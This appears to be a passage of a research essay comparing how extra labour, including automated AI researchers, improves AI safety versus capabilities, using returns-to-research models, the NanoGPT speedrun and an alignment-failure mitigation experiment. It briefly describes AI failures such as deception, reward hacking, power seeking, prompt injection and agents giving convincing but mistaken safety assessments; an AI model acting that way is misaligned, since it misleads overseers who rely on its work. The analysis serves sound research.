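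The 1/z comes from ignorance about how hard the problem is. In an earlier essay in the series, Cotton-Barratt considered a problem that yields nothing until researchers have put in some unknown amount of work. The derivation goes like this:

1. If we don't know even the order of magnitude of the difficulty, a reasonable starting assumption is that each doubling of effort, between some lower and upper limit, has the same chance of solving the problem.
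2. After z units of work without success, the difficulty must lie between z and the upper limit y.
3. The chance that the next unit solves the problem is then 1/(z × ln(y/z)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a safety problem has already taken 5,000 researcher-years and might take up to 5 million. Doubling the total effort has about a 10% chance of solving it, and one more researcher-year has about a 0.003% chance. For a capabilities problem that has taken 200,000 researcher-years and might take up to 200 million, doubling the total effort also has about a 10% chance, but one more researcher-year is a fortieth as likely to solve it as in the safety case.

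Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than scale or neglectedness, because a logarithm shrinks differences in difficulty. Raising the upper limit from 100 times past effort to 10,000 times only halves k. However, k can be close to zero for problems that may be impossible or are certainly far from a solution.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* develops this into a rule of thumb that the tractability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range. It starts from a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and most problems that are solvable at all seem easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable would be fully solved by a single doubling, which is rare. Even if the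 rule is right, it doesn't settle the comparison between AI safety and capabilities, because a hundredfold difference in tractability could outweigh the advantage of having had a fortieth of the past effort.

### When neglect is a bad sign

A field may have few researchers because people have overlooked it, or because they looked and found no way to make progress. The same essay quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because it had no way to attack them. One reply to the essay adds that a very neglected field may lack the organisations needed to use new resources.

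80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good proxy only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that it is a weak proxy when other actors have similar values, are well informed and are fairly rational. AI companies don't fit that description very well. They earn money from more capable models, while much of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to people outside the company, so they have a reason to underinvest in safety even where the research is promising. This explains why safety as a whole is small, but not why researchers within safety might choose some problems over others. If they avoid the most important problems because nobody knows how to start, neglect is evidence of a low r.

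Past effort is harder to count when work done for other purposes also contributes to a field. Few people study how to prevent ageing, for example, but much of biomedical research helps indirectly. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the direct work and lowers the solvability score to compensate. In r/S, we can add the indirect work to S. If safety had inherited knowledge from machine learning worth 20,000 researcher-years, its effective past effort would be 25,000 researcher-years, and 50,000 more would improve safety 3-fold instead of 11-fold.

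*Against neglectedness* also objects that neglectedness ignores how steeply returns diminish. The formula r/S accounts for this through r, but nobody has a reliable estimate of r for safety. The paper's other objection is that the framework doesn't apply where progress does little good until the work is complete.

### The law of logarithmic returns

All of this assumes that returns diminish in a particular way. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to expect this in whole fields as well as in single problems. It claims that in areas with many different problems, total benefit tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, "over a reasonable range", so each doubling of resources adds about the same benefit. It cites data on drug approvals, experience curves and past research progress in support.

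The theoretical argument holds only if the difficulty of problems varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no single discovery accounts for most of the benefit.

For example, say a field has ten problems that each take 1 researcher-year, ten that take 10, ten that take 100 and ten that take 1,000. All are equally valuable, and researchers solve the easiest first. The four groups take 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years in total, respectively, so every tenfold increase in effort yields roughly the same benefit.

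Cotton-Barratt checked whether logarithmic returns depend on how researchers choose problems. If researchers know everything and always pick the problem with the most benefit per unit of effort, returns are still roughly logarithmic over a central range. If they know nothing and work on every problem at once, returns fall a little more slowly. In a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, the marginal return would halve as total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units if returns were logarithmic. When researchers worked on everything at once, it fell by a factor of only about 1.4, but with 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted halving.

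The law of logarithmic returns follows from the simple version of Jones's law if each doubling of A is equally valuable. When A is proportional to S^r, each doubling of S adds the same amount to the logarithm of A. Total benefit therefore grows with the logarithm of past effort, and the benefit of one more researcher-year is proportional to r/S, so it falls as S grows.

The optimistic and opposing arguments differ on whether harder problems are more valuable. If the important safety problems are also the hard ones, solving many easy problems may achieve little. Suppose that in the forty-problem example a problem's value is proportional to its difficulty. Then every researcher-year produces the same benefit, and being early in the field brings no advantage. If only the hardest ten problems matter, the first 1,110 researcher-years produce no direct benefit.

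Cotton-Barratt also warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. AI safety may well be near its beginning, and the optimistic argument assumes that it is.

A reply to the hundredfold essay describes logarithmic returns as a default for problems we know little about, and gives the COVID-19 vaccine as a case where we knew more. When the virus emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Going from $1 million to $2 million couldn't have paid for developing a vaccine and distributing it to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. The early doubling would have been cheap because so little had been spent, but it would have had almost no direct benefit. Early spending could still have been worthwhile if it attracted more.

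### What to measure

If safety research has achieved almost nothing so far, an 11-fold gain may still leave it far short of what is needed. Calculating the labour required to reach a given level of progress is a separate problem, and it requires a way to measure that progress.

With r at 1, 50,000 researcher-years add the same absolute amount of progress to a field whether it is young or old. Safety's 11-fold gain is larger than capabilities' 1.25-fold gain because safety starts from a lower level, so being young is an advantage only if proportional progress is what matters. It is reasonable to focus on proportional progress when measuring the computation needed to reach a given AI ability, because each halving lets a developer do twice as much with the same hardware. Safety progress has no agreed unit, which Chan and colleagues suggest may itself make safety harder to accelerate than capabilities.

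One possible measure is years of human progress, meaning how long today's researchers would have needed to do the same work. It has the advantage of applying to any field. In the version of the example with 1,000 safety researchers and 40,000 capabilities researchers, 50,000 researcher-years is 50 years of work for the safety field and 1.25 years for capabilities.

But those numbers hold only if neither field would have grown. If both had kept growing at 20% a year, safety would have reached the same total after about 12 years and capabilities after 1.1. The measure also counts work instead of results. If a field is pursuing the wrong questions, 50 years of work at its usual rate might be worth very little.

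The share of the problem solved is closer to a result, but someone has to define the whole problem first. An 11-fold gain takes a field from 0.1% solved to 1.1%, or from 5% to 55%, and a field that starts at 10% can't make an 11-fold gain. The definition can also shift as a field advances. Another reply to the hundredfold essay suggests that people tend to redefine problems so that the problems are always mostly unsolved. For instance, people don't think of global undernourishment as more than 90% solved, although fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. In AI safety the problem itself may grow, because stronger models can bring new dangers. Researchers could then learn a great deal while the share solved fell.

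A percentage also doesn't show whether partial progress has any value. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, where a proof missing one step out of 100 is worth far less than a complete one. If we measure the share solved by effort, most of the progress has no value until the proof is complete, whereas measuring it by benefit shows no progress until then.

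Partial work regains some value when we don't know how much work a solution needs, because any extra effort might complete it. In the earlier example, a safety problem might take anywhere from 5,000 to 5 million researcher-years, and adding 50,000 gives about a 35% chance of solving it. If we knew the problem needed at least 100,000, the same labour could not solve it, though it would bring a solution closer.

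Risk removed is the measure closest to the purpose of safety research, but nobody can observe it. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates it in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. It assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points. If returns are logarithmic and 350 people already work in the field, one more career averts 49 microdooms. The linear model gives 10, and a model in which a tenth of the people have most of the impact gives an average of 286. With 620 people instead of 350, the logarithmic estimate falls to 28. These differences come entirely from the assumptions, because none of the models uses data on how much risk any piece of research has removed.

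Gan measures safety knowledge by how many times it halves the hazard, meaning the monthly risk of a catastrophe. This makes proportional progress meaningful, because each halving removes the same fraction of the remaining hazard. In Gan's scenario, the hazard from the most advanced model is about 57 times the limit that a regulator would allow, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If the hazard falls in inverse proportion to progress, an 11-fold gain provides only about 3.5 halvings, which leaves the hazard at about five times the limit. The 57 is an illustration, not an estimate, because the scenario takes its main inputs from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

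Risk also depends on capabilities, so it can rise while safety research is making progress. In Gan's scenario without regulation, safety knowledge cuts the final hazard to less than a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. Even so, the hazard rises over 18 months from about 0.5% a month to a rate that would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. We would need to measure both safety knowledge and risk to see that the research helped even as the danger grew.

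Automated labour could make the measurement problem worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even without trying to sabotage the work, because many tasks in alignment research lack clear criteria for success. In that case, a large increase in labour could raise measured progress much more than it reduced risk.

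## How fast returns are falling in capabilities research

The optimistic argument depends on researchers having already solved most of the easy problems in capabilities. The field has received far more labour than safety has. But a heavily researched field can still gain from extra effort if its r is high, or if new easy problems keep appearing.

In Jones's law, each time a technology doubles in quality, research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep up the same percentage rate of improvement. Effort therefore has to double if r is 1, but has to grow between 9- and 16-fold if r is 0.25 to 0.32, the range estimated for the US economy.

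### Chess programs and other software

The best data on software come from the chess program Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues measured its progress from 2013 to 2024 by converting each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so effort has to rise about 2.3-fold for each doubling of efficiency.

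Testing effort didn't rise in step with the program's efficiency, which made it possible to estimate duplication and depletion separately. The estimated parallel exponent λ was about 0.39, so doubling the number of tests sped up progress by only about 31%. The main weakness is that causation may run both ways, since developers may run more tests when they already have a promising idea. The number of tests also measures computation as much as people's work.

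Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort gives an r of 2.4 for Stockfish, almost three times the careful estimate. For AI itself, researchers can do little better than this simple division, so the estimates in the rest of this section could also be far off.

The evidence for the US economy figure is weaker than its frequent use suggests. Research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that 66 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that research effort, as they measured it, had no effect on productivity.

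They also made estimates for four other kinds of software. SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits. The reinforcement learning figure tracks how much practice a system needs to learn a task.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval | Rise in effort needed per doubling |
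|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.6-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.5-fold |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 1.2-fold |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.9-fold |

Each row compares one average rate of improvement with a count of people who published on the subject. The rate for SAT solvers is inferred from a finding that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The statistical method also started from the assumption that r was equally likely to be above or below 1, so medians near 1 partly reflect that assumption.

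*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which give an r of about 1.4. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the duplication in the chess data. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but raises the 76% figure to 87%, so the speed of any acceleration is even less certain than r.

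### Efficiency and effort at AI companies

Algorithmic efficiency is the most useful measure of progress for current AI systems. It is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r for algorithmic efficiency with the same simple division.

The estimates of efficiency growth they collect range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. One estimate, 3-fold, covers only the long first stage of training on large amounts of text. The highest is Anson Ho's best guess for the whole training process, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold (*The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Epoch AI, 2026).

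Estimates vary widely because few companies still publish how much computation they use and models soon reach the top of any benchmark, which leaves few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that implies training efficiency improves more than 200 million-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) made comparisons of this kind and found a median improvement of about 10-fold a year, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, is a steadier measure, and it fell about 700-fold by 2026, or 2.5-fold a year.

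Research effort has grown quickly, with staff numbers at the leading companies rising 2- to 3-fold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues use 3-fold annual growth for both efficiency and effort, which makes r equal to 1. If efficiency has been growing 10-fold a year, with the same growth in effort, r is 2.1. Across Ho's interval, r ranges from 0.6 to 3.6.

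*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) looks mainly at the computation needed to run a model rather than train it. Falling prices for models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions suggest that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. Pooling this estimate with three others gives 2.5-fold. Since staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, r is about 1.1.

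These ratios could be too high or too low. AI companies draw on ideas from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly than company payrolls. Including that work would lower the estimated growth of effort and raise r. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Effort may now be growing much faster than 3-fold a year, which would make r lower unless efficiency is also improving faster.

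The ratios also count labour and computation together, so they overstate the returns to automated labour alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If companies divide their money sensibly between the two inputs, labour's share of the cost is roughly its share of the effect. An r of 1 for both inputs together then means an r of about 0.33 for extra labour without extra computation, which is close to the figure for the US economy.

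### Whether progress in capabilities can feed on itself

Better models make researchers more productive, and more productive researchers make better models. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong this loop has to be for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one point is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their threshold follows in three steps:

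1. With training computation fixed, raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency.
2. With an r of 1, 15% more efficiency takes 15% more research effort.
3. Each extra point therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive, or the loop dies down.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI help. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found a 1.4- to 2-fold gain, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

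The gap between 9% and 15% isn't large given how uncertain r is. If efficiency has been growing 10-fold a year, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point is enough. The gain per point is also probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. To reach the 15% threshold, productivity would have had to rise about 12-fold over those 16 points. Anthropic's staff have since informally given the same figure, although their models had improved further by then. The loop was probably not self-sustaining when Cunningham and colleagues wrote in September 2026, but their calculation doesn't show that it was far from becoming so.

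### What one more percent costs in the NanoGPT speedrun

Totals for whole companies don't show the cost of individual improvements. In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) measured that cost directly for the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight identical chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

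METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and related discussion. For those six records, the model's estimates were about 37% below the contributors' own, so METR scaled up all the model's estimates. The combined result is about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

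The cost of each 1% improvement showed no clear rise after January 2025, while training time fell from about three minutes to a minute and a half. Taken at face value, this means that β was about zero and ideas weren't running out. Over the same period, the contest's total labour rose from about $50,000 to $250,000. If that were all the relevant past effort, the formula r/S would predict a fivefold rise in that cost.

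But the remaining ideas may still have been getting harder to find. Both contributors felt that they were, and that better tools and intuition made up for it. The hours are also rough estimates. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours and the language model estimated about 7. METR itself doubts that the effort required would stay constant over a wider range.

Before January 2025, each 1% had cost only about $200. In an earlier note, METR (2026) sorted the records by whether contributors had imported an idea from a paper or software library, adapted one, or invented one during the contest. The early records were mostly imports and adaptations. Inventing an improvement takes about eight times as much labour per 1% as importing one, which helps explain why costs jumped once contributors had used up the ideas they could borrow. Safety research may also be making progress at low cost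 for now, because it can borrow ideas from a much larger neighbouring field.

METR then compared people with AI agents. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people paid the same amount. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than people for the same money, and above it, less. METR started six models from the March 2026 record and gave each up to five days and $10,000 for model use and computing time. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran every apparent improvement more than 40 times.

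GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements, so their horizons are zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and about 50% of GPT-5.5's were good enough to adopt. The maintainer described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs", though GPT-5.5 also found a better way to load training data.

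The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If each 1% cost people $1,000 to achieve, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120. If it cost them $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The starting record included some earlier work by agents, which probably left less for new agents to find.

Prime Intellect (2026), an AI company, has since run a similar test on 18 models, including stronger models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for up to eight days each. The company is not strongly convinced that methods from such contests scale up or would be used in real model training. The same doubt applies to METR's results, although Muon, an optimiser invented for the speedrun, is now widely used.

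The agents' returns collapsed within the first few thousand dollars of spending, on a problem where people's costs had stayed level through about $200,000 of labour. So one kind of researcher can nearly exhaust a problem on which another can still make progress.

### Why a large field can keep finding easy problems

The research literature contains some signs that AI ideas are getting harder to find. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* found that, in about 6,600 AI papers from 1983 to 2023, the numbers of authors and references per paper rose over time. Its author first took this as good evidence that researchers need to know more than they used to, but conceded that the evidence was weak after a reader replied that graduate students now face pressure to publish more and collaborate to do so.

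Even if each line of work gets harder, researchers can open new ones. Ho lists an estimate that training language models to reason at length before answering raised scores on some science and mathematics tests about as much as using 10 times the training computation would have. A new approach like this brings settings to tune and tools to build that few people have worked on yet.

This can narrow the gap between the two fields considerably. In the earlier example, one more researcher-year improved safety by 0.02% and capabilities by 0.0005%. Suppose a new approach to capabilities has had only 2,000 researcher-years of work, also with an r of 1. One more researcher-year then improves that approach by 0.05%. If each 1% improvement in the approach makes AI systems 0.1% better overall, the researcher-year improves capabilities by 0.005%, which is ten times the average for the field and reduces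 safety's lead from fortyfold to fourfold.

Some parts of capabilities research run out of room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the code that controls how chips do their calculations. If it already runs at half the best possible efficiency, further work can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to.

More computation also makes more ideas usable. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, and suggests that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex algorithms. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, according to Ho, but it became very important for larger ones. Researchers also need computation to test which ideas work, because many that look good on small models fail on large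 ones. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computation went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

Capabilities researchers keep getting new easy problems as long as computation grows. A burst of automated labour on a fixed stock of chips would get much less of this benefit.

### How much of the progress comes from scale

A more sceptical account attributes most measured progress to computation. By one widely used estimate, language model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changed individual components of a small model and measured how much computation each version needed. Together, the improvements they tested produced only about an 8-fold gain, and adding published estimates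 for the ones they didn't test still gave less than 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the rest by scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. Its advantage grows with the amount of computation, from 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. They calculate that the switch gave a 352-fold gain at the scale of large training runs in 2023. A better rule for dividing computation between the size of a model and the amount of training data added another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that they could reconstruct.

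If this is right, researchers made two big discoveries and companies then got most of the gains by buying more chips. Dividing efficiency growth by research effort would therefore overstate what researchers contributed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from the same line of work that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. With research effort tripling each year, these rates imply r values of 0.37 and 0.83.

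The choice of baseline can make efficiency appear to improve even when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all share one modern design. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twofold when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The experiments behind this account used small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and the headline figures come from extrapolating the trend to training runs about 100,000 times larger. The experiments also didn't test improvements in training data, which Ho thinks account for much of the real progress. Models kept improving in the year before Ho wrote, though training computation grew little, and better data explains that more easily than scale does. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering the initial training text to be a one-time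 gain, but think automated labour could help supply data, such as practice tasks, for later stages of training.

They also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because companies were scaling up. If computation were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for other kinds of improvement. The past record would then understate what labour could achieve without more chips.

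### How depleted the field is

Capabilities research is mature in the sense that it has used a great deal of labour, but the evidence doesn't show that little is left to find. The central estimates of r for chess and for AI companies range from about 0.8 to 1.1, at least two and a half times the figure for the US economy. Any value from 0.4 to 2 is defensible. For labour without extra computation, r is probably near the bottom of that range or somewhat below it.

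Safety's advantage per researcher-year therefore has to come from its small amount of past effort, not from the exhaustion of capabilities research. When both fields gained 50,000 researcher-years in the earlier example, safety needed an r of only 0.09 to match capabilities, whose r was 1. If r in capabilities is 2, safety needs 0.19, and if it is 0.33, safety needs only 0.03. But when each field gains labour in proportion to its past effort, safety needs an r as high as that of capabilities. An r of around 1 is a demanding standard, and nobody has measured r in safety research.

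## Which problems automated researchers can solve in each field

The calculations so far assume that an agent's labour is equivalent to a person's. That assumption failed on the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents ran out of improvements but people kept finding them. If the same happens in safety research, a young field full of easy problems will gain from automation only to the extent that agents can solve those particular problems.

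### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare a research problem to an apple tree on which each apple is a possible improvement. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. Agents pick quickly and cheaply, but only up to a certain height. The share of apples below that height is the agents' reach, h. The model is one equation:

improvements remaining = h × e^(−u − a) + (1 − h) × e^(−u)

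- u is human effort: spending on people, multiplied by the rate at which they find improvements.
- a is agent effort, calculated the same way for agents.
- The first term covers improvements within the agents' reach, where both search. The second covers the rest, where only people do.

The exponentials mean that each unit of effort finds a fixed share of whatever the searcher can still reach.

Suppose people have already found half the improvements in some algorithm, and h is 0.6. Agents can reach 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points. An agent run with an effort of 2 finds about 86% of those 30, or 26 points. An identical second run finds 86% of the 4 reachable points left, which is 3.5 points, and a third finds half a point. Further runs never find the 20 points that are out of reach.

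An agent run may be worth a week of a person's work, but a second run adds little because the first has already found most of what both could find. On what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the agents of March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work on a well-studied algorithm.

A better model raises h. If the next generation has an h of 0.7, another tenth of the apples come within reach. People have already picked half of those, so progress jumps by 5 points and stalls again. After that, people find the same share of the remaining apples per unit of effort as before. Most models of automated research instead predict a lasting acceleration, because they treat AI as either a multiplier on researchers' speed or an addition to their number. Cunningham and Shetty, however, expect the jumps to blur together in practice,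 because companies release new models every few months, people's discoveries create openings for agents, and AI also helps people work faster.

Let h be the share of problems that agents can solve. The first dollar spent on agents solves more problems than a dollar spent on people only if h times the agents' speed advantage per dollar is above 1. If agents search ten times as fast per dollar and h is 0.6, it pays to run them until they have solved about 93% of the problems within their reach, then switch to people. If h is 0.1, even the first dollar spent on agents does no better than a dollar spent on people.

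The evidence behind the model comes mostly from optimising code. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent working for two days on a program that trains a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, and about 20 of them together improved training time by 11%. Karpathy hadn't found these changes by hand, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. In another test, an agent made one calculation 142 times faster just by replacing slow code with a standard library. METR cautions that agents may do well on textbook or toy problems without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimised heavily.

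Reach also differs within capabilities research. Cunningham and Shetty guess that it is low for the long first stage of training, where testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. They expect it to be higher for prompts and for the software around a model, where a test takes minutes. Reach can also rise quickly. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of the open problems left by Paul Erdős, with about six hundred remaining. AI systems have since proved much more famous theorems.

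### Safety and capabilities on the same model

Cunningham and Shetty wrote about capabilities research, and I apply their equation to both fields below only to illustrate it. Suppose people have yet to make 90% of the possible improvements in safety and 20% of those in capabilities. In each field, agents can never add more than h times the share that remains.

| Reach in safety | Reach in capabilities | Most agents can add in safety | Most agents can add in capabilities |
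|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 54 points | 12 points |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 27 points | 14 points |
| 0.16 | 0.7 | 14 points | 14 points |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 9 points | 14 points |

With equal reach, safety gains four and a half times as much as capabilities. Capabilities gains more only when reach in safety falls below about 0.16, less than a quarter of the reach in capabilities. But this threshold depends on what share of the improvements in capabilities remains, and the evidence on that is weak. If 60% remain instead of 20%, agents with a reach of 0.7 can add 42 points in capabilities, and safety needs a reach of 0.47 to match that.

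Points on this scale are shares of a field's possible improvements, whereas Jones's law uses proportional progress. Cunningham and Shetty give a conversion between the two. When only people have worked on a field, the logarithm of 1/(share remaining) equals u, the human effort so far. Agents that make every improvement within their reach add ln(1/(1 − h)) to this, whatever the age of the field. Their contribution is therefore worth a fixed amount of human effort, which matters more in a field that has had little of it.

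In the last row of the table, people have put 0.105 units of effort into safety, and agents add another 0.105. With r at 1, that doubles the level of progress. In capabilities, people have put in 1.61 units and agents add 1.20, which raises progress 1.75-fold. By this measure, safety still gains more with a reach of 0.1, but capabilities gains more below about 0.08. The choice of measure changes the threshold by a factor of two, but either way the comparison depends on whether agents can do much in safety.

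The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **People usually take the easiest improvements first.** In the equation, they pick from all heights equally. If they had instead picked strictly from the bottom, and people and agents found the same things easy, the lowest 10% would be gone in safety and the lowest 80% in capabilities. With a reach of 0.6 in both fields, agents would then add 50 points in safety and nothing in capabilities. With 0.1 and 0.7, they would add nothing in either. The truth is probably somewhere between, since agents find some things easy that people find hard.
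- **The tree doesn't grow.** In practice, new approaches add easy improvements, as they have in capabilities.
- **Thinking is the only input.** Agents also need computation to run experiments, and a shortage of it would slow them down, probably more in capabilities.
- **All improvements count equally.** If the valuable ones in safety are near the top of the tree, clearing the bottom achieves little.

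Cunningham and Shetty also sketch a version in which reach rises as agents and people pick more apples. Progress then sustains itself if enough improvements lie just above the agents' current reach. They regard this version only as a proof of concept, but it suggests that improvements in capabilities produce agents with more reach, potentially in both fields, while most improvements in safety don't. The next jump in safety would then depend on progress in capabilities.

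Finally, the equation assumes that whoever finds an improvement can recognise it. In code optimisation, timing the code shows whether a change made it faster. Safety research has a similarly clear check only where there is an agreed test, and the best evidence on which safety problems agents can solve comes from those with such a test.

### Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported what happened when Anthropic's agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. The ten were:

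- sycophancy, or abandoning a true answer to agree with the user
- jailbreaks, where a disguised harmful request succeeds
- prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

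For each failure the agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The process went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research and wrote up each relevant method as a short recipe.
2. Five other agents then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
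3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected any method that used test data or copied its answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent started again. This continued for up to 48 hours, or until scores stopped rising.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which lowers the score for uneven results. Closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gives 40%, and making no progress on even one benchmark gives zero. A method also failed if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

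The agents made progress on all ten failures, and according to Anthropic they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. More importantly, the improvements carried over to situations the agents hadn't trained for. On a further benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, a tool in which one AI model generates adversarial conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another, the trained models did better on almost every failure.

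This generalisation depended on using several benchmarks at once. When one team of agents worked against a single prompt injection benchmark, its method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and made results 12% worse on another.

An earlier Anthropic experiment gave similar results on the single problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and closed 97% of the performance gap to a model trained on correct labels.

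Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted a written proposal and never saw its score, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. In the headline figures for deception, agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but these figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best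 human proposal.

A second comparison is more informative about reach. Chen and colleagues started 30 fresh runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. On these problems, at least, agents didn't need a person to suggest an approach. They cost about $4 an hour in model use, against $150 for a researcher. If an hour of each were equally productive on problems within reach, a reach of 3% would be enough to justify using agents, though the $4 excludes the computing time for training.

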